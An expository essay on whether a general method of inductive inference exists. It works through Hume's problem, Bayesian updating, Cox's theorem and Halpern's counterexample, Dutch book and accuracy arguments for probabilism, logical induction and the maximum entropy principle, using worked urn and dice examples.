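# Inductive Inference from Incomplete Information: Is There a General Method?

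## What it means to reason from incomplete information

Inductive inference means drawing conclusions that the available information supports but does not logically guarantee. A doctor does this when diagnosing from symptoms, as does a physicist who extends a law from measured cases to unmeasured ones. The main question is whether one procedure could handle every such problem. In *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics*, the physicist Ariel Caticha (2008) asks, "Is there a general method for handling uncertainty?" and then, more modestly, whether there are at least rules that an ideally rational agent could follow in principle. The answer depends a good deal on what one expects such a method to do.

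### Deduction, induction and Hume's problem

A shopper who picks a loaf from a shelf where every loaf contains wheat can deduce that this loaf contains wheat. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, and nothing the shopper learns later can weaken the inference. The shopper also infers by induction that the loaf will be nourishing, because loaves that looked like it have been nourishing before. Here the premises may all be true and the loaf may still make the shopper ill. New information, such as that the bakery has changed its flour, can also justify withdrawing the conclusion.

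Dictionaries often define induction as inference from particular cases to a general law. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* rejects this definition as too narrow. The shopper, for example, reasons from past loaves to one more loaf and needs no law about bread. Induction can also go from the general to the particular. If nine rabbits in ten are white, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be white, though it may be brown.

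The bread example comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume granted that everyone infers "this one will" from "such loaves have nourished me", and he asked what argument supports the inference. He allowed for two kinds. A demonstrative argument, as in geometry, establishes something whose denial is a contradiction. But a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, since one can clearly imagine a body that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire. The other kind of argument draws on experience, but every such argument already supposes that the future will resemble the past. Defending that supposition by appeal to experience is "evidently going in a circle".

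Arguing that induction will work because it has worked so far is circular, since that step is itself an induction. The record therefore supports the rule only for someone who already trusts it. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, the newer entry in the same encyclopedia, illustrates this with a rule called counterinduction: when most observed cases have gone one way, conclude that most cases do not. Counterinductive predictions have mostly failed, which by the counterinductive rule is a reason to expect them to succeed, so a rule can pass its own test and still be worthless. Some philosophers, including David Papineau, concede the point but reply that an inductive defence of induction was never meant to convert a sceptic. It shows people who already reason this way that their beliefs are coherent, which has some value but is much less than Hume asked for.

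Hume attributed the expectation to custom, a habit of the mind, and did not want to give it up. He observed that although eggs look alike, nobody who has tasted one expects them all to taste the same. We form firm expectations only after a long run of uniform cases, yet Hume could find no reasoning that would draw a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from one. Inductive support comes in degrees, and a method must account for how the number of instances affects it.

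### Probability and Bayes' rule

Hume's argument rules out a proof that the next loaf will nourish, but not obviously a proof that it *probably* will. Henderson recounts how the mathematics of probability has been applied to this weaker claim.

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). If several alternatives exclude one another and together cover every case, their probabilities add up to 1. Frequentists interpret a probability as the share of trials in which an event occurs over a long run. Bayesians interpret it as a degree of belief, so they can speak of the probability of life on Mars even though, as Caticha remarks, there is no natural set of trials to count.

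The conditional probability P(a | b) is the probability of a given that b is true. The product rule uses it to build up the probability of two statements together: P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b | a). Since "a and b" is the same statement as "b and a", this must also equal P(b) × P(a | b). Write h for a hypothesis and e for a piece of evidence, set the two products equal, and divide by P(e):

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

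This is Bayes' theorem, which relates probabilities that a person holds at one moment. Adopting P(h | e) as the new probability of h, once e has turned out to be true, is a further step called conditioning or Bayes' rule. The probability of h before this step is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Giffin (2009) distinguishes the theorem from the rule in *Maximum Entropy*.

An example with two urns shows how the rule works. Urn A holds three white balls and one black, and urn B holds one white and three black. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a white ball from it without revealing which urn it is. The probability of choosing A and drawing white is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and the probability of choosing B and drawing white is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The total probability of drawing white is therefore 1/2, and dividing 3/8 by 1/2 raises the probability of A from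 0.5 to 0.75. The ball is put back, and a second draw from the same urn is also white. Repeating the calculation with 0.75 as the new prior raises the probability of A to 0.9.

Suppose instead that the choice of urn had favoured B, so that the probability of A started at 0.1. The first white ball would raise it only to 0.25, and the second to 0.5. An observer who started at 0.1 would therefore be undecided after the same evidence that left the other observer nearly convinced, though neither would have made a mistake.

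People often forget the prior when the evidence looks impressive. Caticha gives the example of a cancer test that is right for 99% of people with the disease and 99% of people without it. If 1% of the population has the disease, a positive result raises the probability of having it from 1% to 50%, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive are as numerous as the 99% of sick people who do.

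The calculation does not solve Hume's problem, because it needs a prior and a model. In the urn case, the model is that each draw comes from the same urn and that every ball in it has the same chance of being drawn. Those assumptions already connect past draws with future ones. They are reasonable for an urn that someone has filled and shaken, but Henderson reports a persistent worry that observations in general cannot be treated as draws from an "Urn of Nature". If the assumptions rest on experience, probability theory shows where Hume's supposition enters the reasoning but does not remove it.

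One can also judge a forecast by its results, whatever its basis. Loss is the penalty for a prediction's error. A common version, squared loss, counts white as 1 and black as 0 and squares the difference between forecast and outcome. After one white ball, the observer who began with even chances gives white a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 on the next draw. The loss is about 0.14 if white comes and about 0.39 if black comes. A rival who always forecasts one half loses 0.25 either way. One draw is very little evidence of which forecaster is better, but total losses over many draws allow a comparison even between forecasters who disagree about everything else. Choosing the penalty is a separate decision. Squared loss never exceeds 1 on a draw, but another standard penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is infinite if that probability was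 zero.

### Data and constraints

In the urn example, all the new information consisted of observations. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) describes a case with another kind of information. A factory makes loaded dice, but its quality control is poor, so the dice differ and nobody knows the bias of any particular one. All that is known about the output as a whole is that face 2 is, on average, twice as likely to come up as face 5. This is a constraint, which excludes every probability distribution that violates the ratio. If a customer buys one die, tosses it and records how often each face comes up, those counts are data.

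Expected values are easy to confuse with sample averages. Suppose that in ten tosses face 2 comes up twice and face 5 once. The ratio matches the factory's, but a fair die produces exactly those counts about one time in ten, and the next ten tosses may well reverse them. The factory's ratio is between the probabilities themselves. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, warned that treating sample averages as expected values leads to inconsistencies, particularly in small samples; in very large ones the difference disappears.

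Conditioning works for the customer's tosses because, for any given bias, we can calculate in advance the probability of each set of counts, which is the P(e | h) that Bayes' rule needs. The factory's ratio has no such probability because it is not the outcome of an experiment that might have gone differently. We could condition on *being told* the ratio, but then we would need the probability of being told it under each hypothesis, and people seldom have any idea what that is.

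In the 2003 paper, Caticha therefore assigned data to Bayes' theorem and constraints to the maximum entropy method, which selects the distribution closest to the prior among those that satisfy the constraints. The two rules agree when the same information can count as both data and a constraint. Caticha still took the need for two rules as one reason to conclude that "there is no universal theory of inductive inference", and the existence of rival axioms for entropy as a second. The first reason did not hold up for long. By 2007, Giffin and Caticha were writing an observation as a constraint that the posterior must give all its probability to the observed value, and maximum entropy then yielded Bayes' rule as a special case. This result does not affect the argument from rival axioms, which does not depend on the distinction between data and constraints.

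### Four demands on a general method

Caticha's lectures divide the task of a theory of inference into describing a state of knowledge and changing it when new information arrives. They also point out a gap: the rules of probability lead from probabilities already assigned to further ones, and do not supply the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* makes much the same division, with separate parts on coherence, on priors and on change over time. Hume's problem adds the matter of success. Someone who asks for a general method may therefore want it to do any of four things:

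1. represent any state of uncertainty;
2. fix the probabilities from which to start;
3. prescribe one way of taking in new information, whatever its form;
4. succeed on every problem, with loss or something similar as the yardstick.

A method can do one of these and fail at another. The observer who gives urn A a starting probability of 0.5 and the one who gives it 0.1 both obey every rule of probability, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. A principle usually credited to Laplace fills this gap in simple cases by assigning equal probabilities to alternatives that one has no reason to distinguish. But it does not determine how far to depart from equal probabilities once there is a reason to favour one alternative.

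Choosing prior probabilities and saying how evidence should change them are separate demands, but an answer to one can restrict the answer to the other. In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) proposes first settling what one's probabilities ought to look like after the evidence is in, then working backward through conditioning to the priors that would lead there.

A sound rule for updating does not ensure success either. Suppose the balls come from a third urn, half white and half black, which the observer has never considered, and the observer conditions correctly on every draw. Each white ball triples the odds on A and each black ball divides them by three, so the odds never settle, and in the long run the observer spends most of the time nearly certain of one wrong urn or the other. The forecasts for white then lie close to 0.75 or 0.25, and their average squared loss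 is about 0.31 per draw. A rival who ignores the balls and always forecasts one half loses only 0.25. More data will not help, because the observer gives the third urn a probability of zero and conditioning cannot raise it. Caticha gives the example of an observer who is certain that Jupiter has no moons and will take the bright spots in the telescope for optical illusions.

Good predictions do not require a theory of belief. A forecaster can copy whichever colleague has the lowest total loss so far, without assigning a probability to any urn, and may do well as long as one of the colleagues does.

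Six positions differ on which of these demands a method can meet and which are worth making. The physicists Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes held that anyone who reasons consistently with degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. Jaynes also devised the original maximum entropy method, which assigns probabilities from constraints. Later defenders, including Caticha, extend it to updating and hold that one should satisfy new constraints while changing one's earlier beliefs as little as possible. Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a weighted mixture of all computer programs. The philosopher John Norton holds that facts about the domain in question warrant each inductive inference, and that no universal rule does. Advocates of meta-induction weight available prediction methods by their past success. In a tradition with deep roots in statistics, a procedure is judged by how often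 it would lead its users into error.

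## The case for probability as the only consistent scale

In 1946 Richard Cox published a derivation of the rules of probability from a few conditions on how degrees of belief should be consistent with one another, without using repeated trials or long-run frequencies. Caticha presents the derivation as a process of elimination: if a general theory of inference exists, it must give the right answers in the special cases where we already know them, and with enough such cases only one theory remains. The derivation therefore shows that if there is a general way to calculate with degrees of belief, it is probability theory, up to a change of scale, but it does not prove that there is one.

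### Cox's derivation

Cox assumed that a reasoner can rank any statements by plausibility, and that real numbers can represent the ranking, with higher numbers for more plausible statements. At this stage, giving 7 to rain and 3 to snow means only that rain is more plausible. The assumption that one number per statement is enough is open to dispute, but the derivation cannot start without it.

Next comes the word "and". How plausible is it that it will rain tomorrow and that the organisers will cancel the match? One can judge this in stages, first the rain and then the cancellation supposing that it rains. Cox assumed that these two judgments settle the answer, so that some function F satisfies

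plausibility of (a and b) = F(plausibility of a, plausibility of b given a).

He gave no formula for F. He required only that the same F serve for all statements.

Now add a third statement, that the organisers will refund the tickets. Let x be the plausibility of rain, y that of cancellation given rain, and z that of a refund given both. The reasoner can combine rain with cancellation and then bring in the refund, or combine cancellation with the refund and then bring in the rain. Both routes lead to the same compound statement, so they must give the same number:

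F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and it rules out many candidates for F. Suppose F were the average of its two inputs, with x = 0.8, y = 0.6 and z = 0.2. The first route gives 0.45 and the second gives 0.6, so the reasoner would assign two different values to the same statement.

Multiplication passes the test, and so does addition. Cox showed that, if F is smooth and increases with each input, every solution is multiplication in disguise. There is always an increasing function G for which

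G(F(x, y)) = G(x) × G(y).

If someone's plausibilities combine by addition, for example, the exponential function turns them into numbers that combine by multiplication. Because G is increasing, replacing every x by G(x) doesn't change the ranking of statements. Caticha compares this to replacing an arbitrary temperature scale with the Kelvin scale, which keeps the order of bodies from cold to hot but simplifies the equations. On the new scale the product rule holds: p(a and b) = p(a) × p(b | a).

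The product rule also fixes the ends of the scale. Once b is known, "a and b" is exactly as plausible as a. By the product rule its plausibility is p(b | b) × p(a | b), so p(b | b), the value for certainty, must be 1. A similar argument gives impossibility the value 0. (It also permits infinity, on an upside-down scale that measures implausibility.)

That leaves "not". Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement determines that of its negation through some function N. Negating twice leads back to the original statement, so N(N(x)) = x. Many functions satisfy this. But a reasoner can also work out the plausibility of "a and b" by way of "not b, given a" or by way of "not a, given b", and the two routes agree only if

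N(x)^k + x^k = 1

for some constant k. Raising every plausibility to the power k preserves both the ranking and the product rule, and it yields the sum rule, p(a) + p(not a) = 1.

Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.8 to no rain may thus be consistent by Cox's standard, since squaring the numbers (k = 2) gives 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. The theorem excludes only degrees of belief that cannot be rescaled into probabilities.

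### What Jaynes drew from it

Edwin Jaynes made Cox's theorem the foundation of an approach to statistics. He imagined a robot that reasons about true-or-false statements and asked what rules its designer should build in. Terenin and Draper (2015) set out his conditions in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*. The robot must represent uncertainty by real numbers, agree with ordinary logic where everything is certain, and adjust its plausibilities in the direction that accords with common sense. It must also use everything it knows and assign the same plausibilities whenever it has the same information.

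Jaynes concluded that probability is part of logic. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, quotes his summary, "probability theory as extended logic". On this view, one can assign a probability to any statement, including one about a unique event, and a statistician who handles uncertainty in any other way risks contradicting himself. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), an essay that takes a similar view, presents Bayes' theorem as a direct consequence of consistency, though conditioning on new evidence still needs a separate argument.

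Applied work still relies on the theorem for this claim. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) cites Cox for a mathematical proof that, given certain natural assumptions, probability is "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". How natural the assumptions are depends on what the proof requires, which turned out to be more than most of its users had noticed.

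### Halpern's counterexample

Cox's argument relies on the requirement that F be smooth. Dubois and Prade described a set of beliefs in which F picks the smaller of its two inputs, so a compound statement is as plausible as its least plausible part. This F satisfies the associativity equation, but it cannot be rescaled into multiplication, because combining any x with itself gives x, and the only numbers that equal their own squares are 0 and 1. The smoothness condition excludes this rule, but a defender of the rule might ask why consistency should require smoothness.

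The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a problem with Cox's proof that remains even if F is smooth. The proof needs the associativity equation to hold for all numbers x, y and z, but a chain of three statements forces it to hold only for the three plausibilities in that chain. Finitely many statements form only finitely many chains, so F need not satisfy the equation elsewhere. Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) uses this freedom to construct degrees of belief that obey a smooth, increasing F but that no rescaling can turn into probabilities.

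His example has twelve possible outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and nearly every degree of belief is a ratio of weights, as in ordinary probability. Each degree of belief in the table is conditional on the outcome lying in the group concerned.

| Weights in the group | Belief in "one of the first two" | Belief in "the first", given "one of the first two" | Belief in "the first" |
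|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 5/11 | 3/5 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 11/19 | 5/11 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 11/19 | 3/11 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 5/19 | 3/5 | (3 − δ)/19 |

The only irregularity is in the last row, where Halpern shifted a tiny amount, δ, from the first outcome to the second whenever the belief is conditional on a set containing the whole group. (He also multiplied the weights in each group by a different power of ten, to keep the groups from interfering with one another.)

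Each row gives one value of F. We can combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two ways. If we start with the first two, we get 5/19 from the second row, and combining that with 3/5 gives (3 − δ)/19 by the last row. If we start with the last two, we get 3/11 from the top row, and combining 11/19 with that gives 3/19 by the third row. The answers differ, so F violates the associativity equation. But someone who holds these beliefs never gets two answers to the same question, because no chain of statements about these twelve outcomes has those three plausibilities in succession.

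Every degree of belief in the example is within a tiny amount, δ, of an ordinary probability. Halpern conjectured that beliefs satisfying Cox's conditions are always close to beliefs that some rescaling would turn into probabilities. He objected only to the proof, and thought there were many other justifications for using probability. His objection applies most strongly to Jaynes, who insisted on starting every problem with a finite set of possibilities.

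In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern withdrew one accusation, that Cox had overlooked the gap. Cox's 1946 paper explicitly assumes that the associativity equation holds for all numbers. Halpern thought this made matters worse, if anything. Cox needed a similar assumption about negation, and in a finite problem both assumptions concern numbers that may never occur as anyone's degree of belief.

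The mathematician Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem by assuming that plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value in every combination. That assumption requires infinitely many statements, so the theorem no longer covers the roll of two dice, as Terenin and Draper complain. They replace it with the requirement that the theory still work when one considers repeating the same event. Van Horn drops most of Cox's machinery and asks that plausible reasoning preserve four properties of ordinary logic. One is that defining a new symbol should not change the plausibility of statements that do not mention it. His requirements lead to probability on finite sets.

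Halpern offers two fixes. One adds irrelevant statements to the problem, such as the results of many coin tosses, until there are enough chains. The other requires the same F for every subject. He calls all the known sets of assumptions "rather strong and, arguably, not natural".

Requiring a single F seems much easier to accept than Halpern allows if one wants a general method. An urn could hold 19 balls, of which 11 are coloured, 5 of the coloured ones are red, and 3 of the red ones are striped. Here 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 do occur in succession, and F must give 3/19 whichever adjacent pair it combines first. The F in Halpern's example cannot handle this urn and works only as a rule for one small problem. Anyone seeking a general method hopes to avoid a collection of such rules. However, a reasoner who distinguishes only, say, five grades of plausibility cannot satisfy the requirement of a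 single F.

### Sure losses

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, derived the same rules by asking how a person would bet. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Cox's theorem alone doesn't rule this out, since the person might be using an odd scale on which 0.6 stands for an even chance. De Finetti ruled out such scales by making each number the price of a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. The person names the price, and an opponent then decides whether the person must buy or sell the ticket at that price.

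At these prices the opponent sells the person both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the person gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. The person also loses if the prices are too low. At 0.4 each, the opponent buys both tickets from the person for 0.80 and collects 1. The person avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

The product rule follows in a similar way, using a ticket on "cancellation, given rain" whose seller refunds the price if it stays dry. Suppose the person prices rain at 0.5, cancellation given rain at 0.4, and "rain and cancellation" at 0.3, although the product of the first two prices is 0.2. The opponent sells the person the ticket on "rain and cancellation" for 0.3, buys the conditional ticket for 0.4, and buys four-tenths of a ticket on rain for 0.2. The person then loses 0.10 whether it rains and the match is off, it rains and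 the match goes ahead, or it stays dry. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to Terenin and Draper, de Finetti showed that prices that don't allow a Dutch book must obey all the standard axioms of probability except the one about infinite sums.

The argument assumes that a person willing to take each bet separately will also take them together. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss describes a method of valuing bets under which this assumption fails. It starts with the worst possible total payoff from all the person's bets, then adds each increase to the next better payoff, multiplied by the person's degree of belief in getting at least that much. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.6 and buys the rain ticket for 0.6 can end up with −0.6 or 0.4. The ticket's value is then −0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 0, so the purchase is acceptable. Buying the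 other ticket for 0.6 as well would guarantee a total of −0.2, so the person declines it.

Degrees of belief of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather therefore lead to ruin only for someone who also adds up the values of separate bets. Oddly, though, someone who does not add them up values a ticket on dry weather at 0.6 when holding nothing else, but at only 0.4 when already holding a rain ticket.

### Sure inaccuracy

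A more recent argument is based on how far a person's degrees of belief are from the truth, rather than on money. The person who gives 0.6 to both rain and no rain has a squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each would produce an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The person can therefore tell in advance that 0.5 for each is more accurate.

We can show the general point by plotting belief in rain on one axis and belief in no rain on the other. The truth lies at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the pairs that add up to 1 form the line between them. Squared error is the square of the distance to the true corner. Moving straight towards the line from any point off it reduces the distance to both corners. But from a point on the line, getting closer to one corner means getting farther from the other, so no other pair has less error in both cases.

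The philosopher James Joyce first used this result in 1998 to defend probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Pettigrew (2017), in *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, breaks such arguments into parts, which include a claim about which measures of inaccuracy are legitimate and a principle of decision, such as that one should not hold beliefs when others are certain to be more accurate. A theorem connects the two. Most of the dispute has been about the measures.

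Norton, in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the choice of error measure assumes the conclusion. He replaced the square with other powers of the error. With only two outcomes, as in the rain example, any power above 1 favours beliefs that add up to 1. With three or more outcomes, only the square does, and even a power of 2.01 or 1.99 fails. If 28 outcomes are treated equally and error is measured by its fourth power, the best belief in each is 1/4, for a total of 7.

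Powers of 1 and below give stranger results. With three outcomes and absolute error (a power of 1), believing each outcome to degree 1/3 gives a total error of 4/3, while believing each to degree 0 gives only 1. Norton concludes that accuracy alone settles very little. He also predicts that every attempt to justify the preferred measure will fail, because a deductive proof needs premises at least as strong as its conclusion.

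That last point applies to every valid proof, including those in geometry. A proof can still persuade someone who finds its premises more credible than the denial of its conclusion, so the issue is whether there is a reason to use the square apart from the result. Some of Norton's examples are also weaker evidence against probability than they look. With the fourth power, a belief of x corresponds to the probability x³ / (x³ + (1 − x)³), so a belief of 1/4 corresponds to a probability of exactly 1/28. For any power above 1, the beliefs that survive are likewise probabilities on a distorted scale, much like the ones that Cox's rescaling removes. So Norton has shown that accuracy does not determine the scale. The absolute error and powers below 1 are a real difficulty, since no rescaling turns zero belief in every outcome into a probability distribution.

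Defenders exclude such measures by requiring a score to be strictly proper, which means that someone whose beliefs are probabilities expects those beliefs to score better than any others. Squared error meets this requirement, but absolute error does not, because a person who believes in rain to degree 0.7 would expect to score better by moving to 1 with no new evidence. Joyce argued that such a move is absurd when the original probabilities are clearly reasonable, such as 1/6 for each face of a fair die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper scores are now the most common choice. Pettigrew's proof of a general theorem for continuous strictly proper scores was faulty, but Nielsen (2022) supplied a correct one in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*.

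Norton replies that the requirement protects only probabilities. If a score must not drive people away from reasonable beliefs, those who think some non-additive beliefs are reasonable will want the same protection for theirs. He doubted that they could state this demand, because they lacked a suitable notion of expected score. Pruss supplies one, using the method of valuing bets described above, and shows that no score can then satisfy both sides. If the theorem applies, certain probabilities score better than the non-additive beliefs in every possible case, so people who hold those beliefs must prefer the probabilities, even though they consider their own beliefs reasonable. Probabilists conclude that the beliefs were unreasonable, but their opponents reject the score instead. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism but not very much. That seems right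 for readers who start out undecided, though the opponents still need to explain which scores are acceptable.

### Uncertainty about logic

All these arguments assume a reasoner who can recognise every logical truth and equivalence, which no human being can. The rules of probability give 1 to every logical truth and equal probabilities to logically equivalent statements. Caticha acknowledges that the theory describes an idealised agent without our practical limitations. He also mentions that one might want to apply probability to the question of whether the nth digit of π is 7. An agent who knows all logical consequences must answer 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. For a distant digit that nobody has computed, 1/10 seems sensible, but a bookmaker who had done the calculation could sell a ticket on a wrong digit to anyone who gave that answer and be certain to win.

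In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues (2016) weakened the betting requirement to fit reasoners with limited time. In their imagined market, a reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders buy and sell at these prices, each using a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

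In this market, the reasoner may at first price both a statement and its negation at 0.6. A simple trader can then sell both tickets and gain 0.20 on each pair. If the error recurred forever, the gains would be unlimited, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its prices converge and that the final prices obey the rules of probability. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 as the list goes on, even when proving the theorems takes much longer than listing them. For digits of π that no fast trader can predict, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10.

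They also gave an algorithm that achieves all this by setting each day's prices so that a combination of traders with limited budgets can make almost no profit. The algorithm is far too slow to use and, more importantly, the guarantees apply only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may break the sum rule, and the theory sets no general limit on how long the correction takes. Probability remains the standard that a limited reasoner should approach, which is a weaker claim than Jaynes made for his robot.

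### What the rules leave open

None of these arguments supplies the probabilities to start from. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) makes this criticism of both Cox's axioms and the standard textbook ones. Jaynes wanted two robots with the same information to agree, but he needed further principles for choosing a prior to ensure this.

No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of the two observers of the urns, who started by giving urn A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Nor can anyone tell in advance whose probabilities are more accurate. Before any ball is drawn, the first observer's squared error is 0.50 whichever urn it is, while the second's is 0.02 if it is urn B and 1.62 if it is urn A.

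## The case for maximum entropy as the rule for new constraints

Conditioning can update probabilities after a white ball is drawn from an urn, but as it stands it cannot use a constraint such as "the expected score of this die is 4.5". Such a constraint should still affect what one expects from the next toss. The maximum entropy method is a rule for updating probabilities on constraints of this kind.

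### Jaynes's die

The standard example comes from lectures Jaynes gave at Brandeis in 1962. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports that the average score was 4.5, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. What probability should each face have on the next toss? Jaynes took the report to mean that the expected score is 4.5, as van Enk (2014) recounts in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*.

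Many distributions satisfy this constraint. One could give faces 4 and 5 a probability of one half each, but nothing in the report excludes the other four faces. Jaynes wanted the distribution that takes the constraint into account and assumes nothing further, and measured this by the entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆).

If one face is certain, H is 0. Two equally probable faces give 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and six give log 6, or 1.79, the largest value possible for a die. The rule is to choose the distribution with the largest H from all those with a mean of 4.5.

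To find it, take a tiny amount of probability from face 3 and give half of it to face 2 and half to face 4. The probabilities still add up to 1 and the mean is still 4.5. At the maximum, no such shift in either direction can raise the entropy, and this works out to the condition p₂ × p₄ = p₃². The same condition holds for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability must be a fixed multiple, r, of the one before:

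pᵢ = rⁱ / Z, where Z = r + r² + … + r⁶.

We still need to find r. A value of 1 gives the fair die, with a mean of 3.5. A value of 1.4 gives a mean of 4.42 and 1.5 gives 4.58, so r is about 1.45. Physicists usually write r as e^λ and call λ, here about 0.37, a Lagrange multiplier. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the mean, so λ must make it equal 4.5. If several expected values are known, each has its own multiplier.

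One can also treat the report as an event and condition on it, but this requires a prior over all the ways the die might be loaded. Van Enk used a uniform prior over all possible sets of six chances and let the number of tosses grow without limit.

| Face | Maximum entropy | Conditioning on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 |
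| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 |

The two answers differ slightly. The second calculation also gives a standard deviation for each chance, about 0.2 for face 6. The gap between the answers is much smaller than that, so van Enk thinks it rather futile to argue over it.

Jaynes's calculation has a starting point of its own, since it treats the six faces as equally probable before the report. Someone who starts from other probabilities, q, should maximise the relative entropy instead:

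S = −Σ p log(p/q).

This is zero when p equals q and negative otherwise, so without a constraint the best choice is to stay at q. Caticha regards every entropy as relative, including Jaynes's, whose formula leaves out the uniform prior. The solution for the die becomes q times a power of r, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. After the same report, a gambler who had thought face 6 half as probable as each of the others would give it a probability of 0.27, instead of the 0.35 that follows from a uniform prior.

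### Why maximise this quantity?

The oldest justification, which goes back to the physicists Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs, is based on counting. Suppose 20 tosses of a die average exactly 4.5. Ten 4s and ten 5s can occur in 184,756 different orders, while one 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s can occur in about 168 billion. The maximum entropy probabilities predict this second set of counts for 20 tosses, rounded to whole numbers.

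*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) gives the general result that, as the number of tosses N grows, the logarithm of the number of orders that produce given frequencies, divided by N, approaches the entropy of those frequencies. When N is large, frequencies with slightly higher entropy can therefore be produced by vastly more orders. If all orders that fit the constraint are equally probable, the observed frequencies will almost certainly be close to those with the greatest entropy.

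This is a fact about the tosses in the record. If we know that the die is fair, a long run averaging 4.5 is a fluke, and every face still has a probability of 1/6 on the next toss. Jaynes also did not think that counting guaranteed a correct prediction. He imagined Mr. A, who knows two mean values, and Mr. B, who knows a third as well. They will predict different frequencies, and even Mr. B may be wrong if there is a fourth constraint. The counting argument supports a prediction only when the information includes every constraint that affects the experiment.

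Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, provided another justification in 1948. According to Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student. Shannon wanted a measure of how much information is missing when one knows only the probabilities. It had to vary smoothly with the probabilities, increase with the number of equally probable alternatives, and come out the same whether one learns the answer at once or in stages. For example, one might first learn whether a fair die landed above 3 and then learn which face it shows. The uncertainties of these two stages, log 2 and log 3, add up to log 6, the uncertainty when one learns the face at once. Apart from the choice of units, only the entropy formula meets all these conditions.

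Caticha wondered whether the condition about stages is necessary, and what is wrong with, say, the standard deviation. One answer is that the standard deviation measures how spread out the outcomes are, not how uncertain they are. A die that shows only 1s and 6s has a larger standard deviation than a fair die (2.5 against 1.7), though its result is much less uncertain. Caticha's more serious objection is that Shannon was studying communication channels. A measure of missing information is not by itself a rule for changing beliefs.

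A forecaster has a more practical reason to use maximum entropy. Suppose the penalty on each toss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the face that comes up. With the maximum entropy probabilities, the penalty for face i is log Z − λi. It falls by the same amount from each face to the next, so its average depends only on the average score. On a die that shows only 4s and 5s, equally often, the penalties are 1.80 and 1.43. On one that shows only 3s and 6s, equally often, they are 2.17 and 1.06. Both average 1.61, as does every other die with a mean of 4.5. Any other forecast will average more than 1.61 on the die whose chances are the maximum entropy probabilities. Maximum entropy therefore has the best worst case, at least for this penalty. For squared loss, a different distribution has the best worst case, with probabilities that rise in equal steps from 0.024 to 0.310.

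### Axioms for changing one's mind

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson wrote down axioms for the updating procedure instead of asking what entropy measures. *The Inference Framework* (2022) calls this a revolution in the subject. Shore and Johnson's principle was that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer. John Skilling later added a process of elimination, in which each known case rules out some of the candidates. Caticha also used this process for Cox's theorem.

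Caticha's version combines the two. It ranks all the distributions that satisfy the new constraint, and if the ranking is consistent, it can be represented by assigning each distribution a number S. At first, S could be almost any function of the probabilities. The known cases all concern what should stay the same, and Caticha (2007), in *Information and Entropy*, sums them up in a principle of minimal updating, under which beliefs should change only as far as the new information requires. Three axioms then determine which function S must be.

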